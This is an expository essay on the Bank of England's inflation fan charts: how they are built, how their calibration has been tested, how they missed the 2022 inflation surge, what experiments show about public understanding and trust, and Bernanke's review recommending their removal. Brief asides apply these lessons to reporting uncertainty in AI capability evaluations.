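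To quantify such a risk, staff run their economic model with the alternative assumption and multiply the resulting change in inflation by the probability the committee gives that assumption. For example, if faster spending would add 0.8 percentage points to inflation and the committee gives it a 25% chance, the mean (the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes) rises by 0.2 points, while the mode stays the same. Staff add up the effects of all the risks they have examined to get the gap between the mean and the mode.

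The forecast also depends on conditioning assumptions, which the forecasters take as given. For the first fan charts, the Bank assumed that UK interest rates would not change. In February 1998 it also began publishing forecasts based on the path that financial markets expected. Britton and colleagues point out that the fan leaves out uncertainty about UK interest rates. The fan therefore shows the range for inflation only if rates follow the assumed path.

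### The two-piece normal distribution

The Bank makes a lopsided curve by joining the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another, scaled so that they meet at the mode. Statisticians call this the two-piece normal distribution. Gustav Fechner described it in a book that came out in 1897, ten years after his death, and others have rediscovered it several times since, according to *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution* (2014). The height of the curve at a value x is

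A × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ₁²)) if x is below μ

A × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ₂²)) if x is above μ

where μ is the mode, σ₁ is the spread below it and σ₂ is the spread above it. The constant A equals √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂), which makes the total probability 1.

Suppose the mode is 2%, the lower spread is 0.8 and the upper spread is 1.2. Then

chance of exceeding the mode = σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂) = 1.2 / 2.0 = 60%

mean = μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁) = 2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 2.3%

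If the inflation target is 2%, this central forecast is on target, but inflation has a 60% chance of being above it. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, criticised using the mode for this reason. Monetary stability was defined by average inflation over several years, and the mode understates the average when the risks are mainly upward.

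To draw the darkest band, the Bank starts at the peak of the curve and moves two points outwards, keeping the curve equally high at both, until 10% of the probability lies between them. It then adds pairs of lighter bands, each pair holding another 10%, and stops at 90%. An ordinary 90% range would instead leave 5% of the probability at each end, and here would run from about 0.8% to 4.1%.

In the example, the darkest band runs from 1.90% to 2.15%, so the mean lies outside it. The whole fan runs from about 0.7% to 4.0%, with a 4% chance of an outcome below it and a 6% chance of one above. The Bank's rule gives the shortest range that holds 90% of the probability. That is the best range to publish if every miss is equally bad, however large. Wallis considered that assumption unrealistic and proposed a fan with equal probability in the two tails instead.

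The chart is white outside the bands. The Bank gives a one-in-ten chance that inflation will end up there, but the chart doesn't show how far out it might go. That omission is tolerable in an inflation forecast for ordinary years, but it would be serious in a chart of possible harm from AI, where the worst outcomes matter most.

### How economists test the ranges

The simplest test of calibration is a coverage count, which records how many outcomes land in each band. It uses little of the information in a forecast, because an outcome just outside the band counts the same as one far outside it.

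The probability integral transform converts each outcome to the percentile where it fell in its own forecast distribution. In the example above, inflation of 3.5% would be at the 87th percentile. Over many well-calibrated forecasts, the percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they cluster around 50, the ranges were too wide, and if they cluster at both ends, they were too narrow. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed percentiles and an even spread. The Berkowitz test converts the percentiles to positions on a standard bell curve and checks whether they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

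A forecaster could pass all these tests by publishing the same long-run distribution every quarter, which would be well calibrated but useless for telling a risky year from a safe one. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts* therefore also measures resolution. Forecasts have good resolution if, for example, they give above-target inflation a higher probability before periods when inflation does exceed the target than before other periods.

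Scoring rules reward both calibration and precision. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the height of the forecast curve at the outcome, and higher scores are better. Suppose two forecasters both expect inflation of 2% and use normal distributions, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other with 1 point. If inflation turns out to be 2.3%, the narrow forecast scores −0.4 and the wide one −1.0. If inflation is 4%, the narrow forecast scores −8.2 and the wide one −2.9. The narrow forecast loses more ground to the wide one in that single miss than it would gain from nine outcomes of 2.3%. *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC* uses a closely related measure to compare the Bank's inflation fans with those of NIESR, a British research institute.

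### Too wide in the calm years

Elder and colleagues counted where inflation and economic growth had landed in the fans published from 1998 onwards.

| Forecast | Outcomes | In the 30% bands | In the 50% bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 11 (46%) | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 8 (36%) | 18 (82%) |
| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 8 (32%) | 13 (52%) |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 5 (24%) | 15 (71%) |

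The two-year inflation fans look much too wide, but Elder and colleagues rightly declined to draw a strong conclusion because the 22 outcomes were far from independent. If they had been independent, 18 or more would have landed in correct 50% bands only about 0.2% of the time. But the Bank makes a two-year forecast every quarter, so neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same period, and one event can cause errors in several of them. Twenty-two quarters contain fewer than three separate two-year periods. A test with 100 questions on only a few laboratory procedures has the same problem.

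Formal tests gave similar results. The inflation fans passed at horizons of up to five quarters and failed both tests at nine. The growth fans failed at short horizons because official statisticians later revised many of the growth figures, usually upwards. After revision, 12 outcomes were above the 98th percentile of the Bank's estimate for the quarter then under way. The fans had been too narrow for the current quarter, and in 2005 the Bank widened them at short horizons.

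Several outside economists, including Clements (2004) and Wallis (2004), had also noticed that inflation was staying unusually close to the two-year central forecast. The ten-year window had probably made the fan too wide, because it still contained errors from a more volatile period. The Bank's errors at nine quarters had a standard deviation of 1.1 points when measured from 1985, but only 0.4 when measured from 1995. As the older errors dropped out of the window, the inflation fan narrowed by almost half, and by May 2005 its standard deviation was 0.5.

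Elder and colleagues saw no compelling case for the Bank to have narrowed the range faster. Nobody could confidently explain why inflation had become so stable, so nobody could be sure the stability would last. They also argued that a risk may have been real even if it never materialised. People can use this argument to excuse any range that is too wide, but it was a good argument here, as the next two decades showed.

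### Too narrow when the calm ended

The May 2005 growth fan had a standard deviation of 1.0 point at nine quarters. *Censored Density Forecasts* (Mitchell and Weale, 2022) found that errors in the Bank's two-year growth forecasts for late 1999 to 2018 had a standard deviation of 1.98 points. The global financial crisis produced many of the largest misses. When Mitchell and Weale fitted a bell curve to only the middle 90% of the errors, its standard deviation was 1.32 points. A fan as wide as the 2005 one would therefore have been a little too narrow for ordinary years and much too narrow for the crisis.

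Inflation forecasts were least accurate after the pandemic. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (January 2026) gives root mean squared errors, which measure the typical miss, with extra weight on large ones.

| Inflation forecast | Typical error, 2015–19 | Typical error, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Two years ahead | 0.6 points | 4.9 points |
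| Three years ahead | 0.5 points | 4.8 points |

A 90% range built from the 2015–19 errors would have extended about 1 point either side of the one-year forecast. The typical error in the later period was more than three times that distance.

In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of the year and then fall. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. The Bank's evaluation covers only the central forecasts, not the fan charts, but an outcome this far off must have been well outside the fan. A more recent fan had an uncertainty parameter of 1.9 points two years ahead, according to the *BoE Forecast Report* by the consultancy Continuum Economics. Even that much wider fan would extend only about 3 points either side of the centre. If forecast errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9 points,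 the probability of inflation exceeding the forecast by 8.2 points or more would be less than one in 100,000.

The Bank estimates that energy prices caused about half of the peak error, and that other global factors explain most of the rest. The gas price it had assumed for the third quarter of 2022 was 77% below the actual price. It had also assumed, based on market prices, that interest rates would rise by 0.45 percentage points, but they rose by 5.15. Higher rates should have reduced inflation, so the error would have been larger if rates had followed the assumed path.

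The conditioning assumptions explain little of the later misses. Two-year inflation forecasts made from August 2021 onwards were too low by nearly 2 percentage points on average. The Bank thinks high inflation probably fed into wages, which then kept inflation high.

The Bank's central forecasts still compare well with others. In the Bank's evaluation, none of the alternatives would have been more accurate overall over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts significantly outperformed common statistical benchmarks. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), an outside review that recommended dropping the fan chart, found that accuracy had worsened at the Bank and, to a comparable degree, at other central banks. This is a good defence of the central forecasts but a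 much weaker one of the ranges, because a range is supposed to allow for shocks that nobody can predict.

The number of misses is only weak evidence that the fans were too narrow. Thirty years contain only 15 separate two-year periods, and outcomes should fall outside a correct 90% range in one or two of them. If the periods are independent, three or more misses would happen by chance about 18% of the time, and the chance could be higher if they are not. The size of the misses is much stronger evidence against using the bell curve to judge how bad the outer 10% could be.

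### Did the skew help?

Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank, who in November 2022 described a "historically large skew" in the inflation fan. The committee saw more risk of high inflation than of low inflation, and it was right about the direction, since its medium-term forecasts after 2022 repeatedly proved too low. But inflation had already peaked in October 2022, so the skew came too late to warn of the surge, though it could still help forecast how quickly inflation would fall.

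The skew also affects how to judge the Bank's errors. The January evaluation tests whether outcomes were above or below the mode on average. If the committee gives more weight to high inflation, the fan implies that outcomes will be above the mode on average, so some of the apparent bias in the forecasts is what the committee said to expect. Elder and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the mean, and the Bank should report both tests.

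### What changes when the tails are missing

Most earlier tests assumed that the two-piece normal curve described the whole forecast, including the white space beyond the bands. Mitchell and Weale argue that the Bank publishes a "censored" forecast, which gives the total probability of landing in that space but not the probabilities within it. Their test checks whether about 10% of outcomes fall outside the fan and whether the rest are spread evenly inside it. It does not measure how far outside the fan an outcome fell.

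The table compares the committee's fan charts with ranges based only on past errors, using forecasts of growth two years ahead and outcomes from 2005 to 2020. Each number is a p-value, and a low one is evidence that the ranges were poorly calibrated.

| Range | Spread inside | Share outside | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's fan | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bell curve fitted to the last ten years of errors | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
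| Bell curve fitted to the middle 90% of those errors | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.26 |

The wrong share of outcomes fell outside the committee's fans, and on the combined test its judgement did no better than a simple calculation from past errors. The calculation that set aside the most extreme 10% of errors did best and is also more stable. Including the pandemic period raised the standard deviation of an ordinary bell curve from 1.98 to 3.20 points, but raised that of a curve fitted to the middle 90% of errors only from 1.32 to 1.43.

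This stability is a drawback if the economy becomes permanently more volatile, because the method treats the first large errors as outliers and the range stays too narrow until they make up more than a tenth of the record. The OBR, the UK's official budget forecaster, faces a similar choice. In *Presenting uncertainty in our forecasts*, it plans to keep its fan charts but explore other ways of building them after shocks unlike those in its data.

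### The Federal Reserve's simpler range

The US Federal Reserve bases its ranges on past errors alone. It adds and subtracts the typical forecast error over the previous 20 years from the central forecast, which gives a range that should contain the outcome roughly 70% of the time. The range is always symmetrical, so it cannot show that the risk is greater on one side of the forecast than the other, but anyone with the record of past errors can reproduce it.

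Mitchell and Weale tested this approach on Federal Reserve staff forecasts of US growth one year ahead, for 1994 to 2014. A bell curve fitted to the latest 20 years of errors passed the test (p = 0.49), but one fitted to all the errors since 1974 failed (p = 0.02). Even a mechanical range therefore depends on a judgement about which years are still relevant.

These results don't show that the Federal Reserve's ranges are better than the Bank's, because the US forecasts looked one year ahead instead of two and the sample ended before the pandemic. A 70% range is also easier to meet in a crisis, because it allows three outcomes in ten to fall outside. The European Central Bank has used an even narrower range of about 57.5%, which for the same bell curve is roughly half as wide as a 90% range. A reader comparing the three charts by eye could easily mistake the Bank of England for the least certain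 forecaster, because it chose to show more of its uncertainty.

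## Do people understand fan charts, and do the charts change what they believe?

The Bank of England's fan charts were too wide in the calm years and much too narrow for the inflation surge. Even a well-calibrated range can fail if readers misunderstand it or if it makes them ignore the forecast. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments, mostly with inflation forecasts, and disagree about whether publishing a range helps or harms the forecaster.

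The most direct test of fan charts is *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, July 2026), a Bank of England working paper. It first compared six ways of showing a forecast, then tracked how people's expectations changed when a forecast turned out to be wrong.

### Which charts can people read?

The researchers showed invented inflation forecasts to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. About 150 members of the public saw each format, with a short explanation beside it. Correct answers earned a bonus.

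The point forecast was a single line. The fan chart added a dark band with a 70% chance of containing the outcome and a lighter band that extended this to 90%. The plain range had dotted lines marking the 99% range, and the box-and-whisker plot marked the 50% and 99% ranges. The dot plot, similar to one the US Federal Reserve publishes, showed the separate predictions of nine forecasters. The speedometer was a dial with a needle at the most likely value and probabilities printed for its coloured sections.

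The table gives the results for the public. For the probability question, people had to say how likely inflation was to land between two values. The accuracy index gives equal weight to reading the central forecast and to three questions about uncertainty.

| Format | Ease of understanding (1–7) | Central forecast correct | Probability correct | Accuracy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | Under 1% | 0.61 |
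| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Plain range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% | 0.64 |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | Under 1% | 0.59 |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 42% | 0.66 |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% | 0.73 |

Half the public and 80% of the experts read the probability correctly from the fan chart. The comparison with the point forecast is less impressive than it looks, because a point forecast shows no probability. The other half of the public got the fan chart wrong even though the explanation gave the probability of each band. The Bank's traditional fans, with a separate shade for every 10% of probability, may be harder to read than this two-band version.

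The speedometer scored slightly higher than the fan chart on the accuracy index, and still did when the researchers gave more weight to either half of the index. With about 150 people per format, a score of 50% has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points, so the difference is too small to mean much. McMahon and colleagues prefer the fan chart partly because people disliked the speedometer. Experts gave the speedometer an average of 3.4 out of 7 for ease of understanding, while every other format averaged at least 5.3. That is a sensible reason to choose the fan chart, since outside an experiment people can skip a chart they dislike.

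### How people misread forecasts and ranges

Many people treat a forecast without a range as a precise one. When McMahon and colleagues asked how much uncertainty a chart with only a point forecast showed, half the members of the public correctly answered that they couldn't tell, while the other half thought it showed little. More than three quarters assigned a specific probability to a range of outcomes, although the chart gave no basis for one. Nearly all the experts recognised that the information was missing.

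Dot plots caused similar confusion. The dots show how much forecasters disagree, and nine forecasters who agree closely could all be wrong for the same reason. But many members of the public, and some experts, took closely grouped dots to mean the outcome was fairly certain. People could easily make the same mistake with a chart of expert opinions about AI risk.

The fan chart corrected only some misunderstandings. With it, 68% of the public understood that outcomes near the central forecast were more likely than outcomes far from it, compared with 54% for the point forecast. But it did not help people understand that inflation might not follow the forecast. With either chart, about 30% failed to choose the correct statement, that inflation was "most likely" to follow the path shown, not that it "definitely" would.

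The cone on US hurricane maps is probably the best-known example of a range that people misread. The National Hurricane Center draws it to show where the centre of a storm will probably go, and it widens with time because forecasts become less accurate further ahead. Many people think the cone shows the size of the storm, so they expect the storm to grow. Others think it covers the whole area in danger, so they feel safe just outside it. Wind and flooding can reach far beyond the centre, and forecasters have traditionally sized the cone so that the centre stays inside it only about two thirds of the time.

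A fan chart is less likely to cause the first mistake, because it isn't drawn on a map where a shaded shape looks like a physical object. Any range with a hard edge can cause the second mistake, which readers of the Bank's plain inflation band made in the 1990s.

### What happens after a forecast misses

Central banks want people's expectations to stay close to the banks' own forecasts, which is called anchoring, because people who expect high inflation may ask for higher wages or raise prices. In the second part of their study, McMahon and colleagues measured anchoring as the distance between a participant's forecast and the central bank's. About 800 people each did the exercise twice, giving 1,600 observations.

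The exercise had four steps:

1. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in an invented economy, along with the central bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years.
2. They saw the bank's new forecast as a single line, a narrow fan covering 70% of outcomes, or a wide fan covering 90%. They could then revise their predictions.
3. They learned actual inflation for the first year, which differed from the forecast by a randomly chosen amount, and could revise again.
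4. They saw an updated forecast in the same format and made their final predictions.

At the start, 65% of predictions for the final year were within half a percentage point of the bank's forecast. That share rose to 90% once people had seen the forecast, then fell back to 65% after the forecast missed. It recovered to 84% after the updated forecast, so the bank regained most of its influence.

The researchers call a miss "unlucky" if it moved inflation away from the bank's forecast for the last year, and "lucky" if it moved inflation towards it. The next table shows how much the fan chart changed the distance from the bank's forecast, compared with a point forecast. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

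| Stage | Effect of the fan chart | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| After the first forecast | 3 basis points further away | Yes |
| After a miss, all types | 1 basis point closer | No |
| After an unlucky miss | 5 basis points closer | Yes |
| After a large unlucky miss | 12 basis points closer | Yes |
| After a large unlucky miss upwards | 25 basis points closer | Yes |
| After the updated forecast, following a large unlucky miss upwards | 4 basis points closer | No |

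McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy. At first, it anchors people's expectations to the central bank's forecast slightly less well than a point forecast does, but it protects the bank when a forecast goes badly wrong. After the worst misses, the expectations of people who had seen a point forecast moved 29 basis points further from the bank's forecast than after other misses, while those of people who had seen a fan chart moved hardly any further.

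Fan charts helped only after bad misses. Across all the misses in the experiment, the average benefit was 1 basis point, which is smaller than the charts' initial disadvantage and could easily be due to chance. The case for fan charts therefore depends on caring much more about the worst misses than about ordinary ones. A central bank might reasonably do so, because it has most to lose when inflation is already surging.

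The 25-point figure is also less certain than it looks. It comes from comparing each person's two attempts. When the researchers compared different people instead, the benefit was about 15 basis points, both in the full sample and in the first attempts alone, where the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28. The benefit after the worst misses is probably real, but its size depends on the method.

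A fan chart may protect a forecaster only until they publish a new forecast. The paper concludes that the protection persists after the updated forecast, but its results don't support this, because none of the differences at that stage was significant in the full sample. In the first attempts alone, people with fan charts were on average slightly further from the updated forecast than people with point forecasts.

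Narrow and wide fans gave almost the same protection after the worst misses (24 and 26 basis points), but only the wide fan helped significantly across all unlucky misses. McMahon and colleagues conclude that admitting uncertainty matters more for credibility than getting its size exactly right. If so, readers may reward a forecaster for publishing a range whether or not it is accurate, and a forecaster concerned only with its reputation would have little reason to calibrate the range.

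The experiment did not test that directly, because every fan in it was accurate. The economy was simulated, so a 90% fan contained 90% of the outcomes. Participants also saw only one miss in each attempt, so they never saw a forecaster's ranges fail repeatedly, as the Bank's must have done in 2022. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be a series of models that each turned out far more capable than the top of the published range. The experiment gives no reason to think a range would protect the evaluator's credibility in that case.

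### Why other experiments found costs

Earlier studies were less favourable to ranges. One possible reason is that many experiments are one-shot, so participants see a forecast and state what they expect, but never learn how the forecast turned out. Researchers can then measure the initial drawback of showing a range, but not any benefit after a forecast turns out wrong. Repeated experiments let them measure both, because participants see how each forecast turned out before deciding how much to rely on the next.

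This difference does not explain the strongest evidence against ranges, which comes from an experiment with repeated rounds. In *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?*, Rholes and Petersen (2020) had participants forecast inflation over two sequences of 30 rounds. (Rholes also worked on the 2026 study.) In the main version, people played in groups of seven, and the group's median forecast helped determine actual inflation. Some groups saw no central bank forecast, some saw a point forecast, and others saw that forecast with a band of one standard deviation around it.

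Rholes and Petersen counted a participant as using the bank's forecast if their own forecast was within 5 basis points of it. For the next round's inflation, 41% of forecasts met this test with a point forecast and 34% with a band. For inflation two rounds ahead, the shares were 31% and 23%. Participants' average error for the next round was 31 basis points with a point forecast and 34 with a band. The band was still much better than publishing no forecast, when only 15% of participants' forecasts came that close.

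In this experiment, inflation would land near the bank's forecast if everyone in a group followed it, so a single clear number helped the group to coordinate. A capability score does not become more accurate because people believe it, so this drawback of showing a band should not apply to AI evaluations. But coordination cannot be the whole explanation, because the band reduced use of the bank's next-round forecast even more when people played alone, from 38% to 25%.

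The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that people initially follow the central forecast less closely when it is shown with a range. McMahon and colleagues found nearly all the benefit of the range in rounds after the forecast had missed badly. Rholes and Petersen averaged over all rounds and did not look at those rounds separately. When McMahon and colleagues averaged over all misses, they also found almost no benefit.

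A survey of 5,000 Canadian households comes closer to a one-shot test. In April and May 2020, Kostyshyna and Petersen randomly assigned people to read one of seven short messages about inflation or none (*The Effects of Communicating Inflation Uncertainty on Household Expectations*, 2023). One message gave the Bank of Canada's forecast of about 2% for the next year. Another, as worded in a later presentation of the study, added that inflation had a 90% chance of being between 1.4% and 2.6%.

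This survey found no immediate loss of anchoring from ranges, although McMahon and colleagues cite it as evidence that point forecasts anchor expectations better at first. People lowered their expectations by about the same amount whether or not they saw a range, and those who saw one were 5 percentage points more likely to give a forecast inside it. The one exception was a message giving professional forecasters' average expectation of 1.7%. Adding their range of 1.2% to 2.1% made people about 6 percentage points less likely to repeat the average, perhaps because the range included the round number 2%.

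A drawback of ranges appeared later, among the least educated participants. Six months afterwards, those who had seen a range expected inflation about 1 percentage point higher than those who had seen a single number. Among more educated participants, ranges lowered expectations by about 1.2 points. Kostyshyna and Petersen infer that people with less education found the ranges harder to process and remember. This is a better argument than any of the laboratory results for using a simple number when the general public has to remember a message for months.

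Ranges may also change what people do. Among people who saw the Bank of Canada's single number, each additional point of expected inflation went with 5.3 points less planned spending growth. With ranges, this link disappeared at first, which could make it harder for a central bank to influence spending through expectations. Kostyshyna and Petersen (2025), in *The effects of inflation uncertainty on households' expectations and spending*, later looked at the same households' actual purchases and found that those who had read a message with a range spent about 4% more over the next six months than those who had read one without. The researchers attribute this to lower uncertainty about inflation, but ranges did not significantly reduce average uncertainty in their results, so the effect on spending still needs an explanation.

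### Do ranges make people's own uncertainty more realistic?

A range could be useful even if it makes people follow the central forecast less closely, because it can help them see how wrong they might be. McMahon and colleagues asked participants for upper and lower bounds that would "almost certainly" include future inflation. Between 65% and 75% gave a range narrower than the interquartile range of past inflation, which covers the middle half of outcomes and was 1.25 percentage points wide. The typical answer was about 1 point wide, while a 95% range would have been about 3.6 points wide if inflation followed a bell curve.

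When people first saw the charts, wide fans increased this by about 0.12 points and narrow fans had no significant effect. The paper says fan charts help the public perceive uncertainty more realistically. The wide fan did move perceptions in that direction, but it closed only about a twentieth of the gap to the bell-curve range. Some of the apparent overconfidence may also come from the payments, because participants earned more for a narrow range that contained the outcome than for a wide one.

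Ranges look better on this measure in Rholes and Petersen's laboratory experiment, where participants in groups predicted the size of their own forecasting errors. Those who saw only a point forecast expected to be wrong by 17 basis points on average for the next round, and were actually wrong by 31. Those who saw a band expected 30 and were wrong by 34. This greater uncertainty looks more like a benefit of publishing the band than the drawback Rholes and Petersen consider it, because it brought expected errors much closer to actual ones, while actual errors grew by only 3 basis points.

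In Canada, by contrast, many people were too uncertain about inflation. Households expected it to be 7% to 8% on average, when it was 1.9%, and the middle half of a typical person's estimated probability distribution was about 6.5 percentage points wide. Seeing the Bank of Canada's much narrower range made the most uncertain people more confident. It seems that a published range can move readers towards the forecaster's level of uncertainty, whether they start out too confident or not confident enough.

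Becoming more confident after seeing a fan chart helps readers only if the forecaster's uncertainty is realistic. One year after the first survey, Canadian inflation was 3.5%, well above the 1.4% to 2.6% range that was supposed to have a 90% chance of containing it. One miss doesn't prove that the range was badly calibrated, but some of the people who became more confident had been right to think higher inflation was possible. The follow-up survey took place in late 2020, before the miss, so the study can't show whether the range protected the Bank of Canada's credibility after it.

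### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Experts often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit they are unsure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, participants read about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a numerical range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

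| Message | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the report's writers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows were not statistically significant. The verbal caveat reduced trust in both the number and its source. When the researchers pooled their four online experiments, the numerical range did slightly reduce trust in the number, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the verbal caveat. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

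The results held for a politically divisive subject. In an experiment about migration from the EU to the UK, people who disliked immigration trusted the official figures less to begin with, but seeing a range affected them no differently from others. The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers took part after seeing one of three versions of an article about unemployment. A range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the new rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not significantly change trust in it or in the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" did not noticeably change how readers saw the figure.

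These findings also held in other countries. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and did not significantly affect trust in its source. A verbal caveat lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

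In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, Kerr and colleagues found that showing a range had no significant effect on trust, whether the number was an estimate of current COVID-19 deaths or a prediction for the following week. The prediction might have had a different result, because people know that nobody can be sure about the future. The study also didn't support the hope that openness about uncertainty would make people trust experts more. In another COVID-19 study, which Kerr and colleagues cite, people who saw predicted deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number.

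These results are mostly good news for forecasters but less clearly good for readers, since trust may have stayed the same partly because people ignored the range. In the second study, people who saw a predicted death toll of 591 a day with a very wide range of 371 to 1,081 rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw no range. In one of the 2020 experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, but this did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. They suggest that people could not tell whether a range was wide or narrow without more context. This fits the finding that narrow and wide fans gave similar protection, and it means an evaluator cannot rely on width alone to show readers how much uncertainty there is.

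These results give AI developers a reason to avoid vague caveats in their reports. A statement that a result "may understate the model's capabilities" is closer to the verbal caveat in these experiments than to the numerical range. It could reduce trust in the developer without telling readers how large the understatement might be. Readers of such reports would probably be more suspicious than the experiments suggest, because the sources in the experiments were mostly official reports, government statisticians and scientists, none of which had a product to sell, whereas an AI developer is usually reporting on a model it wants to release.

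Volunteers in an experiment also have to look at what the researchers show them, while people outside experiments may never see the range. Bernanke's interviews for the Bank of England raised this problem. Canadian households believed on average that their central bank's inflation target was 6.7%, although the true target of 2% is public and had not changed for years. In Kostyshyna and Petersen's study, only 8% to 35% of participants, depending on the message, already knew the information they were given.

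### Do financial markets react to the ranges?

Traders read forecasts for their work and have money at stake, so they might use a fan chart more carefully than the public does, but there is very little evidence about this. In 2020, Rholes and Petersen knew of only one study, by Rholes and Sekhposyan, of how markets respond to the uncertainty in a central bank's forecasts. In that study, short-term bond yields moved at least as much when the Bank of England changed the width or skew of its fans as when it changed the central forecast.

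McMahon and colleagues cite research by Hansen and others suggesting that markets learned more about uncertainty from the text of the Bank's Inflation Report than from its numbers. If so, researchers could mistake a reaction to the text for a reaction to the fan chart, because the Bank publishes both together. It also publishes the central forecast at the same time, which makes the fan chart's effect even harder to isolate.

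Even a clear reaction would not show that traders had understood the probabilities. They might read an upward skew as a hint that the Bank is about to raise interest rates, and trade bonds for that reason. Readers of an AI capability result might likewise take a higher upper end of the range as a sign that the developer is about to delay a release.

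## What are the objections to fan charts, and do scenarios do better?

In July 2023 the Bank of England announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, would review its forecasting. He held about 60 interviews, spent three weeks at the Bank and sat in on one interest rate decision. In his review, published in April 2024, he recommended that the Bank eliminate its fan charts.

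Bernanke objected to how the Bank made its fan charts and how little anyone used them, not to showing uncertainty. His review accepts that the charts dramatically illustrate how uncertain forecasts are, and that past errors are a defensible starting point for their width.

### Bernanke's case against the charts

The Monetary Policy Committee rarely adjusted a fan's width. It adjusted the skew more often, and its choices could carry over from one forecast to the next. Bernanke watched the process, interviewed the people involved, and concluded that these adjustments appeared to have little or no explicit basis in data or quantitative analysis. The charts therefore gave a false sense of precision.

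This criticism is stronger for the skew than for the width, which came mostly from past forecast errors. Even when staff calculated the skew with a model, as they did in the 1990s, the committee judged the probability of each risk. If a risk would add 0.8 percentage points to inflation, raising its probability from 15% to 35% moves the mean from 0.12 points above the central forecast to 0.28. A single inflation outcome could not show which probability was right.

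The Bank also draws separate fans for inflation, growth and unemployment, although the same events affect all three. Higher energy prices, for example, can raise inflation and reduce growth. Bernanke found that when the committee adjusted one fan, it did not systematically adjust the others to match. Even well-calibrated separate fans don't show how likely the risks are to occur together. Suppose inflation has a 5% chance of being above its fan and growth has a 5% chance of being below its own. The chance of both is 0.25% if the two are independent and 5% if they always happen together.

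To make the fan charts consistent, staff would have to run hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which Bernanke considered impractical. It probably was impractical with the Bank's software at the time, which left staff to do many steps by hand. Better software would weaken this objection.

Bernanke's criticism of the conditioning assumptions is aimed at the central forecast, but it also affects the fan, because the Bank draws the fan around that forecast. The assumptions sometimes produced forecasts that the committee almost certainly didn't believe:

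- In February 2021, the Bank forecast high unemployment because it assumed that the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people unable to work during the pandemic, would end on schedule. Most people expected the government to extend it.
- In August 2022, it forecast high inflation and a long recession, on the assumption that the government would not help households with their energy bills.
- In November 2022, it forecast a long recession largely because financial markets expected higher interest rates than the committee probably did.

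The Bank uses outside assumptions partly so that the committee doesn't have to take a public position on future interest rates or government budgets. But market interest rates are an awkward substitute for the committee's own view, because they include compensation for risk and the Bank usually averages them over a period that ends a week before the decision. Even without these problems, they would reflect the average of the possible future rates, while the central forecast is supposed to show the most likely outcome.

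A fan around such a forecast shows the range of outcomes under conditions that the committee doesn't expect. An AI evaluator would make a similar mistake by forecasting what a model will be able to do next year while assuming that nobody will build better tools for it.

Bernanke's last objection is that hardly anyone used the charts. Most of the journalists and market participants interviewed thought the charts communicated little, even about how uncertain forecasts are, and the media rarely showed them. This is good evidence that the charts did not reach the public, but not that people could not understand them. In McMahon and colleagues' experiment, half the members of the public could read a probability from a simple fan chart. Bernanke's proposed replacement might get even less attention, since it would mostly be a section of the same long report.

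### What Bernanke would publish instead

In the new section, the Bank would chart its past forecast errors, explain the recent ones and describe anything it had changed as a result. It would also discuss the main risks and describe in words how uncertain the outlook was and whether the risks were mostly on one side. The Bank would stop publishing mean forecasts, which it calculates from the skew of the fans. It would keep the central forecast but give it less prominence.

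A chart of past errors contains much of the information in an unadjusted fan. If two-year forecasts have typically missed by 1.5 points, readers can apply that margin to the latest forecast themselves. The verbal assessment is a weaker substitute because a phrase such as "elevated uncertainty" could mean errors of one point or four.

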